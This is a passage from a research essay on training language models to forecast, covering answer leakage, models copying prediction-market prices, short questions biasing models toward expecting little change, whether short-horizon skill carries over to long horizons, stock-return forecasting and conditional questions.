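The same model looked almost three times as accurate with Exa's filtered results as with those saved in advance. Most of the 10% in the first row was either facts that were already public or false alarms by the model that checked for leaks. Date filters fail partly because websites replace the contents of a page without changing its date, as when a preview of a game becomes a report of the result. Many pages also have no date. Exa's filter let these through, but discarding them would have removed most of the documents that Tao and colleagues collected.

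Removing every page with later information would still not reproduce the results of an earlier search. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018 and found the city's virology institute prominently in the results, though it became famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. The pages may have been old, but a present-day search engine had ranked them. The safest defense is to save search results while the question is open, as Tao and colleagues do every two days. A fixed archive of dated news with a simple keyword search is cheaper and works for past events, though it may miss useful articles.

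If some of the articles used in training leak the outcome, training also rewards the model for finding the leak and trusting it completely. On an open question, the model may then trust a rumor or a confident prediction in the same way. In their 2025 experiments, Turtel and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 look for leaked information in the news and removed the affected questions, but they describe this check only for the test set. Their reported accuracy is therefore better protected against leaks than their training is.

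The choice of questions can leak answers even if the articles do not. For example, someone might have asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. If a researcher included this question in a set of resolved questions in 2025, the answer had to be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Conversely, a question about whether something will happen before 2036 can have resolved by 2024 only if the event has already happened. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in this way. A model trained on such questions could learn to predict yes when a deadline is distant. Researchers can avoid this by including only questions whose deadlines have passed, whatever the answer, as Turtel and colleagues did for their test set.

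A model may also have been trained on information about events after its stated knowledge cutoff. GPT-4o, whose official cutoff was October 2023, responded that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of their November meeting. This may have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a November visit. Researchers can remove the doubt by using only events from after the model's release, but this leaves a shorter period from which to draw questions.

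### Copying market prices

A prediction market's price is often more accurate than any forecast a model can produce on its own. In the 2025 Turtel experiments, copying Polymarket's price would have improved the starting model's Brier score more than twice as much as training did. Training therefore strongly rewards a model with access to the price for repeating it. The resulting forecasts are accurate, but a user who can already see the market learns nothing new from them.

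GPT-4.5 may be an example. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports that it was the most accurate language model in an earlier round of ForecastBench, with a Brier score of 0.101. According to Good Judgment, the Forecasting Research Institute found a correlation of 0.994 between the model's forecasts and the market prices it had been shown. A correlation of 1 would mean that the forecasts rose and fell in exact proportion to the prices. The high correlation means that the model's own research rarely changed its ranking of the questions by much. It does not prove that GPT-4.5 copied each price, since a model that moved every price halfway toward 50% would also have a correlation of 1.

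Hiding a question's market price does not always work, because a model can find market forecasts through an ordinary search. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test that compared an AI forecasting system, the market and superforecasters on US Federal Reserve interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did about as well as the market, and the superforecasters did better. The test covered at most about 15 decisions, since the Fed normally meets eight times a year, and Good Judgment sells the superforecasters' forecasts. According to the AI's explanation for April 2026, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". For September 2025, it had started from Polymarket and a tool that calculates probabilities from futures prices.

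Tao and colleagues guard against this by removing search results that show the question's price. When they gave Gemini 3.8 Flash the prices, its forecasts moved about halfway to the market's. Its Brier score improved by 0.018 but was still 0.010 worse than the market's, which it could have matched by copying the prices exactly.

Paleka and colleagues suggest showing models the market price and measuring how much they improve on it. This measure works for a leaderboard, but using it as the reward would not change training with GRPO. The market's score is the same for every answer to a question, so subtracting it from each reward leaves the differences between the rewards unchanged.

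Another way to find out whether a model knows something the market doesn't is to mix its forecast with the price. Write P for the price, M for the model's forecast, o for the outcome and w for the weight given to the model. The mixture is P + w(M − P), and its Brier score differs from the price's by

2w(P − o)(M − P) + w²(M − P)²

If the model tends to differ from the price in the direction of the outcome, the first term is negative on average, and the mixture beats the price when w is small enough. A model can therefore add information to the market price even if it is less accurate than the market. If the model copies the price, M − P is zero and the mixture gains nothing.

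Results differ on whether combining a model's forecasts with the market's improves on the market alone. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that its system was slightly less accurate than the market on 1,610 questions, but that combining the two beat the market alone. Tao and colleagues combined four models' forecasts with market prices on only 144 questions, and even a mixture weighted toward the market did worse than the market alone.

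## Why short questions teach a model to expect little change

Training on short questions can teach a model to expect too little change over longer periods, even when the scoring rule is proper and every resolution is correct. Little changes in most months, so a model that expects nothing to happen will usually be right. Sempere made this argument about human forecasters in the 2023 essay *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for the next few weeks but may be a bad one for the next few decades. Forecasters may also be unable to tell where such an intuition came from, which makes it hard to set aside.

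Sempere gives the example of a world with a 2% chance each year of a pandemic or another large catastrophe. The average wait for one is 50 years, and until it happens, people who forecast about 0% build a better record than people who forecast 2%.

### An error that grows with the horizon

If the yearly chance stays at 2%, the chance of at least one catastrophe in t years is 1 − 0.98ᵗ. The table shows what a forecaster loses by answering 0% over different periods. The last column shows how many independent questions it takes for an honest forecaster's expected lead to reach twice its standard error.

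| Period | True chance | Expected Brier cost of answering 0% | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.17% | 0.000003 | About 9,500 |
| One year | 2% | 0.0004 | About 780 |
| Ten years | 18% | 0.033 | About 70 |

A model loses almost no score by rounding the monthly chance down to zero. If it also answers zero to the ten-year question, it loses about 12,000 times as much. That loss is larger than the improvement in score that Turtel and colleagues got from training their model in 2025.

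A model can avoid this mistake. If it has learned the correct monthly rate, it can calculate the ten-year chance, and if it starts from the historical frequency of pandemics, it doesn't need the monthly rate. But thousands of short questions may instead teach it that such things don't happen, and its scores on monthly questions would be almost the same either way.

### How weak the correction is

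Consider the one-year questions. When nothing happens, the forecaster who says 2% does worse than the one who says 0%, but only by 0.02², or 0.0004. When the event happens, the first forecaster does better by 1 − 0.98², or 0.0396. The average over both cases is a lead of 0.0004 for the honest forecaster. The standard deviation of the difference on a single question is 0.0056, which is 14 times as large. In general, for a true chance q, the number of questions needed is

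n = 16(1 − q) / q

which gives 784 for a chance of 2%.

Sempere's example needs a slight qualification, because the no-change forecaster leads until the catastrophe happens but usually falls behind once it is scored. After 49 quiet years, the forecaster who said 2% is behind by a total of 0.0196 points. If the catastrophe comes in year 50, that forecaster gains 0.0396 and ends up 0.02 points ahead. The no-change forecaster would still lead after the catastrophe only if more than 99 quiet years came first. But 36% of 50-year periods contain no catastrophe, and in those the no-change forecaster finishes ahead.

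The log score penalizes the no-change forecaster more heavily than the Brier score does when the event happens. With a floor of 0.1%, the loss is 6.9 for the lowest permitted forecast and 3.9 for a forecast of 2%. That difference offsets the lower forecast's advantage on 156 questions where nothing happens, compared with 99 under the Brier score. The number of questions needed falls from about 780 to about 420. But events are still rare, and until one happens the lower forecast also scores better under the log score.

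GRPO weakens the lesson further by subtracting the group's average score. Suppose a model gives four forecasts of 0%, 1%, 2% and 5%, and the event happens. All four answers lose at least 0.9 Brier points, but their advantages run only from −0.039 to +0.058, compared with −0.295 for the worst answer in the Real Madrid example. A shock therefore has little effect on the model when all the forecasts gave it a low probability. If the developer keeps dividing by the standard deviation, training also pushes forecasts clustered around a correct 2% toward 0.04%.

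No-change forecasts did well in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Individual forecasters did not beat a program that always predicted no change, or another that extended the current trend. The Institute attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events that did not happen and about quantities that move slowly. The forecasters' median did better than individuals, with weak evidence that it beat the no-change program but none that it beat the trend program.

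### Few shocks in a short window

The 780 questions must be independent, and a single shock can decide many questions at once. A pandemic, for example, would affect questions about flights, school closures, share prices and elections. Several of the training sets described earlier contain thousands of questions, but they may still include fewer than 780 independent ones.

If 1,000 questions come in groups of 50, and outcomes within each group have a correlation of 0.5, the questions carry about as much information as 39 independent ones. The standard formula divides the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ is the correlation.

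If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, a two-year training window has only a 4% chance of including one. For the seven-month window that Ye and colleagues used, the chance is about 1%. Asking about the catastrophe every month adds more questions but doesn't make the window more likely to include one, so most models trained this way would learn only from periods without a catastrophe.

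Developers can get more shocks by asking about many kinds of rare event. With 100 independent kinds, each with a 2% chance per year, about four would happen in two years. A model could then learn that rare events as a class do happen, but not whether they are becoming more common. The table compares a constant rate with one that starts at the same level and doubles every two years.

| | Constant rate | Doubling rate |
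|---|---|---|
| Kinds of event, out of 100, that happen within two years | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Chance that a given kind happens within ten years | 18% | 84% |

The two-year count typically varies by about two from chance alone, so we can't tell the two cases apart from that count. But the correct ten-year forecasts for them differ by 66 percentage points.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters of AI progress faced this problem in early 2025. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) says that AI had been improving faster since 2024, but it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one. Todd also expected benchmark gains to be too linear. On a steady logarithmic trend, a rise from 2% to 4% corresponds to a later rise from 10% to 20%, not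 to 12%.

The table lists some forecasts that were too low. FrontierMath is a mathematics test, LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming test, and the revenue figures are annualized.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of the gold-medal result AI achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad | AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025 |
| Subject experts, 2022 | 8.6% chance of the same | As above |
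| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | Median of about 2054 for solving an open problem such as a Millennium Problem | AI solved one in September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025 | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters | $90 billion combined revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

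The Millennium Problems are seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would do so by December 2027.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize problem that asks whether the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that they sometimes can. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026).

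A second solution followed on 20 November, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's Claude model, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes a 17-million-line proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the steps with several checking programs the next day.

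The forecasters who gave 5% had allowed for some acceleration. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems since 2000, a rate of about 4% a year, or 2% for the half year that remained. The actual acceleration was much greater. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts dozens of open problems solved within a few months by AI, or by people with heavy AI assistance.

### Low forecasts and strict resolution criteria

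A low probability can also reflect a question's resolution criteria. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Problem by each of three years. In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains his answers of 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

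Mayland gave 2% for 2027 because he took "solved" to mean that the Clay Institute had accepted the solution. It does so only two years or more after publication, so a solution from September 2026 cannot count before September 2028. On that reading, the 2027 question will resolve no, and his 2% will get a nearly perfect score even though AI has solved two of the problems. His forecast for 2030 was well above the panel's medians, which were about 20% for both experts and superforecasters.

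Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is stricter in a different way, requiring the AI to work independently and its proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered. Whether the 5% forecast from summer 2026 was wrong also depends on its criteria. If they required a Clay Institute prize, the forecast would still be on course to score well, since nobody had claimed one by early December.

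### Is the error systematic?

Even if the 5% event did happen, the forecasters could still be calibrated, because events that calibrated forecasters rate at 5% should happen one time in twenty. Suppose someone is 80% sure that a group of forecasters is calibrated, and gives the other 20% to the view that events the group rates at 5% really happen 30% of the time. Seeing one such event should raise the probability of the second view from 20% to 60%, which is a large change but far from proof. If the group had made 20 independent forecasts of 5% and only one of the events had happened, the evidence would favor calibration over the second view by about 55 to 1. A list of surprises is therefore hard to interpret without the forecasts that went as expected.

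Several surprises on one subject are also weaker evidence than they appear. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores AI reached on three benchmarks, and 2.3% to the Olympiad result. If the four results were independent, the chance of all of them occurring would be about 1 in 32,000. But faster general progress in AI would make all four more likely, and if they always occurred together the chance could be as high as 2.3%. The subject experts did better, averaging 24.6% across the four compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters.

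The same forecasters expected too much change in climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines captured 10,000 tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with median forecasts of 320,000 and 600,000. A general habit of expecting little change would not produce these errors, so the forecasts about AI may have been too low for a reason specific to AI.

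Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" but adds that some experts don't think there is a problem. The best evidence for their view is Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which reviews 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025.

| Measure | Value at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
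| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters expected rapid change and were mostly close on the benchmarks. They were not typical, since half of them thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030, but their FrontierMath forecast still shows that the pace was predictable. They expected about 40% by the end of 2025, while Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, later expected 32% by the end of 2026.

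The respondents' largest error, on revenue, fits the problem of a rising rate. Many appear to have assumed that revenue would keep growing two- or threefold a year, but it grew almost fivefold. They also overestimated public concern about technology, so not all their errors were underestimates.

Older forecasts of AI don't show a consistent bias either. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed an expert survey covering 32 milestones and judged it "just right" overall. But some early researchers expected far too much. A history from Open Philanthropy cites a claim that John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade.

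Recent forecasts of AI capabilities were more often too low than too high, but this was not true of forecasts of AI's wider effects. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds that some people who predicted capabilities well by extending logarithmic trends did worse on politics and culture. Forecasters who corrected for underestimating AI capabilities by expecting faster change everywhere would probably make new mistakes.

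### What this implies for trained models

These records come mostly from people, and from AI systems not necessarily trained on short questions, so they do not show that such training makes a language model expect too little change. The five forecasting setups that Bosse and colleagues tested had the opposite tendency, giving probabilities that were too high on average.

Some AI systems give low probabilities to large changes. When Astral Codex Ten asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on data centers, FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. They gave 7% and 8.8% to a halving of respiratory infections by 2040, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Most ambitious projects fail, so these forecasts may be right, and low probabilities alone are not evidence of bias.

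The habit a model learns would also depend on the period its training questions come from. Sempere suggests that forecasters had adapted to years of relative technological stagnation, much as startups had adapted to low interest rates. A model trained on AI questions from 2026 might instead learn that progress always beats expectations, and would then be too optimistic if progress slowed.

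## Whether short-range skill carries over to years and decades

Nobody has yet scored a real ten-year forecast by a model trained on short-resolving questions. The earliest training experiments described here date from 2024, so those models' ten-year forecasts could not reach their deadlines before 2034.

People already use language models to forecast decades ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard that publishes the median forecast of four leading general-purpose models. One question is whether AI will cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. In September 2026, the median forecast was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Human experts had given 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100 on a similar question. A constant risk of 0.01% a year would add up to only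 about 0.24% by 2050, so the models were not simply extending their forecast for the next year. The institute cites the models' parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench as a reason to take such forecasts seriously. That reason holds only to the extent that skill on questions about the next few months carries over to questions about 2050.

### Reasons to expect transfer

Much of forecasting is the same at any horizon. Whether a question is about next month or 2040, a forecaster has to find the relevant facts, look up how often similar things have happened, weigh conflicting evidence and turn it into a probability. A model that improves at these steps on short-range questions could apply the improvement to long-range ones.

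Calibration seems especially likely to carry over. Suppose events to which a model assigns a 90% probability happen 80% of the time on monthly questions and 60% on ten-year questions. Training on monthly questions would teach it to assign 80% instead. That is still too high for the ten-year questions, but it reduces the expected Brier penalty for overconfidence on them from 0.3² = 0.09 to 0.2² = 0.04. A correction learned at one horizon helps at another as long as the model errs in the same direction at both and the correction isn't too large.

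Training has improved calibration on questions unlike those used in training. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues tested their model on 500 new questions generated in the same way as the training questions and on the 293 that people had written for Metaculus. Calibration error fell by 0.113 on both sets. The Brier score improved more on the Metaculus questions (by 0.068) than on the generated ones (by 0.045), perhaps because the Metaculus questions are about prominent events with more news coverage. *Curating the Future* reports that OpenForecaster's calibration also improved on popular benchmarks unrelated to its training.

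These results show transfer between sources and tasks, but don't test transfer between horizons. Turtel and colleagues trained on horizons from days to several weeks and did not break down their results by horizon. Skills did not always carry over even between short-range questions. For example, Chandak and colleagues' training on questions asking for a name or place did not improve yes/no forecasts. Ye and colleagues' model may have partly learned starting estimates for typical Polymarket questions, which would be of little use for a question about 2045.

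### Reasons to doubt it

The causes that matter most over a few weeks may not be the ones that matter over decades. Suppose a quantity grows by 0.2% a month on average but also moves up or down at random, typically by 2%. In a single month, the typical random movement is ten times as large as the growth. Growth accumulates in proportion to time, while independent random movements accumulate only in proportion to the square root of time. After ten years, growth has added 24% and the typical random movement is about 22%.

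Suppose a quantity tends to grow, so the chance that it will be higher than today is 54% for next month and 86% for ten years from now. A forecaster who ignores the growth would give 50% for any future date, which worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0016 on the monthly question but by 0.13 on the ten-year question. A model trained on monthly questions can therefore easily keep a habit of expecting little change.

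Over decades, developments that no forecaster has considered also have more time to occur. Forecasters can't assign the right probability to a possibility they never thought of, however carefully they weigh the evidence. Sempere suspects that forecasters often don't have the correct hypothesis in mind about AI, and gives the example of observers who failed to predict the rise of large language models.

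People improve at forecasting by making predictions, checking them and adjusting, but Sempere points out that they can't do this many times when each check takes years. Reinforcement learning has the same limitation. Training on short questions rewards a way of reasoning only if it improves short forecasts, so methods that help only with distant questions, such as estimating how long a new technology takes to replace an old one, never earn a reward. Forecasters may also put less effort into questions that nobody will grade for years.

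The researcher Lukas Finnveden makes a broader version of this argument in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). Finnveden compares building technology (such as programming, biology research and robotics) with understanding the world (such as forecasting, policy and geopolitical strategy). Building technology usually provides better feedback, since people can check, for example, whether a program runs. It is also easier to describe with precise mathematical models and to divide into specialized parts, and it is less exposed to political bias. Understanding the world more often requires combining messy information from many fields.

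Finnveden accepts that all four differences have exceptions. A new drug can take years to test, for example, while an election forecast gets a clear answer on a known date. The argument is more convincing for long-range forecasts than for forecasting in general. Developers can usually measure whether a new technology works, but a forecast that it will cause an irreversible catastrophe by 2050 may have no answer for decades. AI trained wherever feedback is plentiful could therefore become much better at creating technologies than at foreseeing their consequences.

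Questions about the distant future also tend to use vaguer concepts. Misha Yagudin, who contributed to Sempere's essay, knows of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI". Even a question about how much work machines have automated becomes unclear when technology changes the work. In Sempere's example, portable music players gave people a different way to listen rather than automating concert halls. A question writer in 2026 can't anticipate every such change by 2046. Several overlapping questions can cover a vague concept better than a single one, but they take more work to write and answer. Developers rarely train models on vague questions, because they select questions with clear resolution criteria.

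### How well people forecast over long periods

The longest available forecasting records are of human forecasts. In *Superforecasting* (2015), quoted by Sempere, the psychologist Philip Tetlock wrote that the accuracy of experts in his earlier research "declined toward chance five years out." He saw no evidence that political or economic forecasters could predict anything ten years ahead, apart from the obvious and an occasional lucky hit.

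According to Sempere, experts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023) had a Brier score of 0.07 on forecasts 25 years ahead. This is better than the scores of most models described so far, but the questions were about things that change slowly. If about 7.6% of the possible changes had happened, forecasting 7.6% for every change would also have scored 0.07, so we can't tell from the score alone how well the experts could predict which changes would happen.

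The two findings are compatible, because predictability declines differently for different kinds of question. The table compares three invented examples. The first is the growing quantity described earlier. In the second, whichever party is in government has a 30% chance of losing power at each election. In the third, a rare change has a 0.3% chance of happening each year. The Brier scores are the best that a forecaster who knows these chances can expect.

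| Question | Near forecast | Brier score | Distant forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the quantity be higher than today? | 54% in one month | 0.248 | 86% in ten years | 0.118 |
| Will today's governing party be in power? | 70% after the next election | 0.210 | 53% after the third election | 0.249 |
| Will the rare change have happened? | 0.3% within one year | 0.003 | 7% within 25 years | 0.067 |

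The quantity becomes easier to predict with time, while the government becomes almost as unpredictable as a coin toss. The rare change becomes harder to predict, but forecasts of it still have a low Brier score after 25 years. Experts asked mostly about governments would therefore look much worse over long periods than equally skilled experts asked mostly about rare changes.

Real forecasts of AI show a similar difference between subjects. Nardo reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions that Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021, and found that the technical predictions mostly held up, while those about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly failed. The successful predictions included the size of the largest training run in 2024 and chatbots that write out their reasoning and then develop into agents. Kokotajlo made both kinds of prediction at the same time, so neither his general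 skill nor the horizon easily explains the difference.

Forecasting skill can also fail to carry over to a new subject, even over a short period. Todd finds that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts did. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Knowledge of the subject apparently helped more here than a strong general forecasting record.

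Dan Luu's review of futurists, which Sempere quotes, found that the more accurate ones knew their subjects deeply and learned from past mistakes, while those who applied a few big ideas to everything did poorly. Language models know something about almost every subject, which could help with long-range forecasts, but training on short-resolving questions does not necessarily deepen that knowledge.

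Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* examined past forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them, partly because many were too imprecise to judge.

### Stock forecasts over days and months

*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to predict the returns on individual shares in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The forecasts covered eight horizons, from 1 to 126 trading days, and the paper reported separate scores for the shorter and longer ones. The models could look up prices, market indicators and about 2.1 million news articles, but only information available on the date of the forecast. They were trained on 3,807 forecasts whose outcomes were known by the end of 2023, and tested on 396 forecasts made between May 2025 and June 2026.

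Guo and colleagues first trained two open models, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, to imitate 3,631 successful investigations. They then used reinforcement learning with a critic, a second network that estimates at each step how well the forecast is likely to score. Training compares each action's result with this estimate instead of with the group average used in GRPO. The smaller model's score rose from 40.7 after imitation to 47.0 with this method, or to 41.4 with GRPO instead.

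A forecast in the right direction scores up to 100, depending on how close it is to the actual movement, and one in the wrong direction scores 0. If a share rises by 5%, a forecast of +3% scores 75 and a forecast of +0.5% scores 18.

| Model | All horizons | 1–10 trading days | 21–126 trading days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, before training | 24.0 | Not reported | Not reported |
| 8 billion parameters, trained | 47.0 | 49.3 | 43.7 |
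| 30 billion parameters, before training | 27.4 | Not reported | Not reported |
| 30 billion parameters, trained | 54.7 | 56.4 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.3, without this training | 52.4 | 48.9 | 57.4 |

The trained 30-billion-parameter model beat GLM-5.3 on the shorter horizons and lost to it on the longer ones. This comparison between different models can't show whether training improved short forecasts at the expense of long ones. That would require the same model's scores at each horizon before and after training, but the appendix gives scores by horizon only for the two trained models and GLM-5.3.

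The overall scores make it very unlikely that training worsened the longer-range forecasts. The test had 232 shorter-range forecasts and 164 longer-range ones. If the untrained 30-billion-parameter model had already scored 52.3 on the longer-range forecasts, its overall score of 27.4 would mean it scored only about 10 on the shorter-range ones. The same calculation gives about 10 for the smaller model too. Training almost certainly improved both groups, though the gains may have differed in size.

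GLM-5.3's lead on the longer horizons may come from having seen some of the outcomes in its training text rather than from forecasting skill, because it was released in August 2026, after most of them were known. It scored 28.1 on forecasts from the last period, March to June 2026, which implies an average of about 64 on the earlier ones. A simple rule that extrapolates recent price movements scored about 42 both overall and in the last period, so the later forecasts were apparently not much harder. The trained models lost only two or three points between the first and last periods.

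Even with scores from before training, the experiment would not test transfer from short to long horizons, because 1,832 of the 3,807 training forecasts had horizons of 21 trading days or more. To test transfer, Guo and colleagues would have to train a copy of the model only on horizons up to ten days and see whether it improved on the longer ones. Even that experiment would provide little evidence about forecasts over years, because the longest horizon, 126 trading days, is about six months.

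One result suggests that feedback at each horizon is useful. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model predicted movements that were much too small by this measure. Multiplying all its forecasts by the same number raised its score from 24.0 to 31.6, and using a different number for each horizon raised it to 34.2. The best correction therefore depended on the horizon, and a model trained only on short forecasts would have to infer the correction for longer ones.

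The scores also come from unusually predictable cases. Guo and colleagues kept a forecast only if the evidence available at the time supported the movement that followed, which they could judge only by knowing the outcome. Of 412 candidates in the last test period, 130 passed. On all 412, the larger trained model's score fell from 54.2 to 35.2, still the best of the systems tested. The smaller one fell from 46.5 to 25.9, below the simple rule's 28.3. They also selected the training forecasts this way, which could make a model rely too heavily on the available evidence.

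The score also rewards exaggeration, so it is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a share has a 40% chance of rising by 5%, a 20% chance of rising by 1% and a 40% chance of falling by 3%. Its mean and median returns are both +1%. Forecasting +1% earns an expected score of 33, while forecasting +5% earns 47. A forecaster who expects no movement and says so always scores 0.

About 79% of the larger model's improvement came from better predicting the size of movements, and the rest from better predicting their direction. Some of the apparent improvement in predicting size may come from learning that large forecasts score well. But the smaller trained model's forecasts also contained information about particular shares, since its score fell from 47.0 to 28.3 when Guo and colleagues shuffled its forecasts among cases with the same horizon.

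### What benchmarks report by horizon

The main forecasting benchmarks provide little evidence about longer horizons. ForecastBench's July 2026 announcement separates results by question type but not by horizon. FutureEval's spring questions all had horizons under five months. Ye and colleagues measured accuracy by the time left until an event closed, but their training events had a median horizon of eight days.

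Even a few weeks' difference in forecast horizon can matter. The Forecasting Research Institute said in October 2025 that it waits 50 days before ranking a model because accuracy over very short periods "isn't always correlated with actual forecasting ability." By July 2026, the institute judged that its preliminary rankings, which appear after about ten days, were robust. This supports using ten-day results to predict a model's place in the 50-day ranking, but not its accuracy over ten years.

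Over long periods, growth is more likely to accelerate, and the process producing the data is more likely to change suddenly. PulseAugur's *More capable LLMs make worse forecasts on specific risk-heavy tasks* reports that ForecastBench-Sim includes such cases and that more capable models tended to forecast them worse, both in simulated epidemics and on real data from finance and public health. The tested models include Llama-3.1, which dates from 2024, so newer models may do better. The result is still a reason not to assume that a model with better scores on ordinary questions will also do better when trends break.

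To measure transfer, researchers would need to ask about the same quantities at several horizons, before and after training, and compare the model at each horizon with a simple forecast, such as the base rate or a continued trend. Brier scores by horizon would not be enough on their own because, as the invented examples show, an equally skilled forecaster can score better over ten years than over one month when the distant question is easier. Models trained only on old text could allow this comparison without a ten-year wait.

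### Conditional questions

People often use long-range forecasts to compare decisions, which requires conditional questions. For example, a government may want to know how likely crime is to rise if police funding falls. Prediction markets rarely include such questions, partly because they have to refund the bets when the condition isn't met. Training has a similar problem, because a forecast about what would follow a funding cut can't be rewarded if the cut never happens.

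Alexander reports that around late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand the questions. Experts who spoke to Alexander expected gradual improvement and thought that in November 2026 AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at such questions. The Institute was preparing a new test, with results due in a few months. The earlier finding may no longer hold for the best models, but it shows that doing well on ordinary questions did not guarantee doing equally well on a closely related type.

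An accurate conditional forecast can also give the wrong answer about cause and effect. Suppose a country has a 50% chance of being in recession before an election. The opposition has an 80% chance of winning during a recession and a 40% chance otherwise. Whoever wins, the economy has a 60% chance of being weak a year later if there was a recession and a 20% chance if there wasn't.

Two-thirds of the opposition's victories then happen during recessions, compared with a quarter of the government's. The chance of a weak economy is 47% if the opposition wins and 30% if the government wins, although the winner has no effect on the economy. Both forecasts are correct, but a voter would be wrong to read the difference between them as the effect of electing the opposition.

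The same caution applies to the dashboard of catastrophic risks. Under the assumption of faster progress in AI capabilities over the next six months, the models' forecast of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. Faster progress might cause some of the extra risk, but it could also be a sign of something else that raises the risk, such as fiercer competition between developers.

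A forecaster can get closer to the causal answer by making a separate forecast for each combination of background conditions. In the election example, the chance of a weak economy is 60% after a recession and 20% otherwise, whoever wins, so the winner's apparent effect disappears. Ten yes/no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which Alexander notes would be far too many for people but manageable for an AI system. The method works only if the forecaster includes the conditions that matter, and no studies have measured how well it works.

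The Forecasting Research Institute is testing conditional and causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which players develop civilizations. Researchers can return to a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times, which is impossible with real history. They can compare a model's forecast of the decision's effect with the actual effect. It is uncertain whether the differences between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts will be similar in the real world.

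*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) gave language models the published plans of randomized economics experiments and asked them to predict the treatment effects. The results came out after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The models substantially outperformed two simple forecasts, one of no effect and one equal to the average effect in other papers, so they can make useful predictions about at least some causal questions. The forecasts tended to be more accurate when the plans were longer, but a government considering a policy for the next twenty years usually has no comparably detailed description of how it will be carried out.

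## Grading a distant forecast by the next forecast

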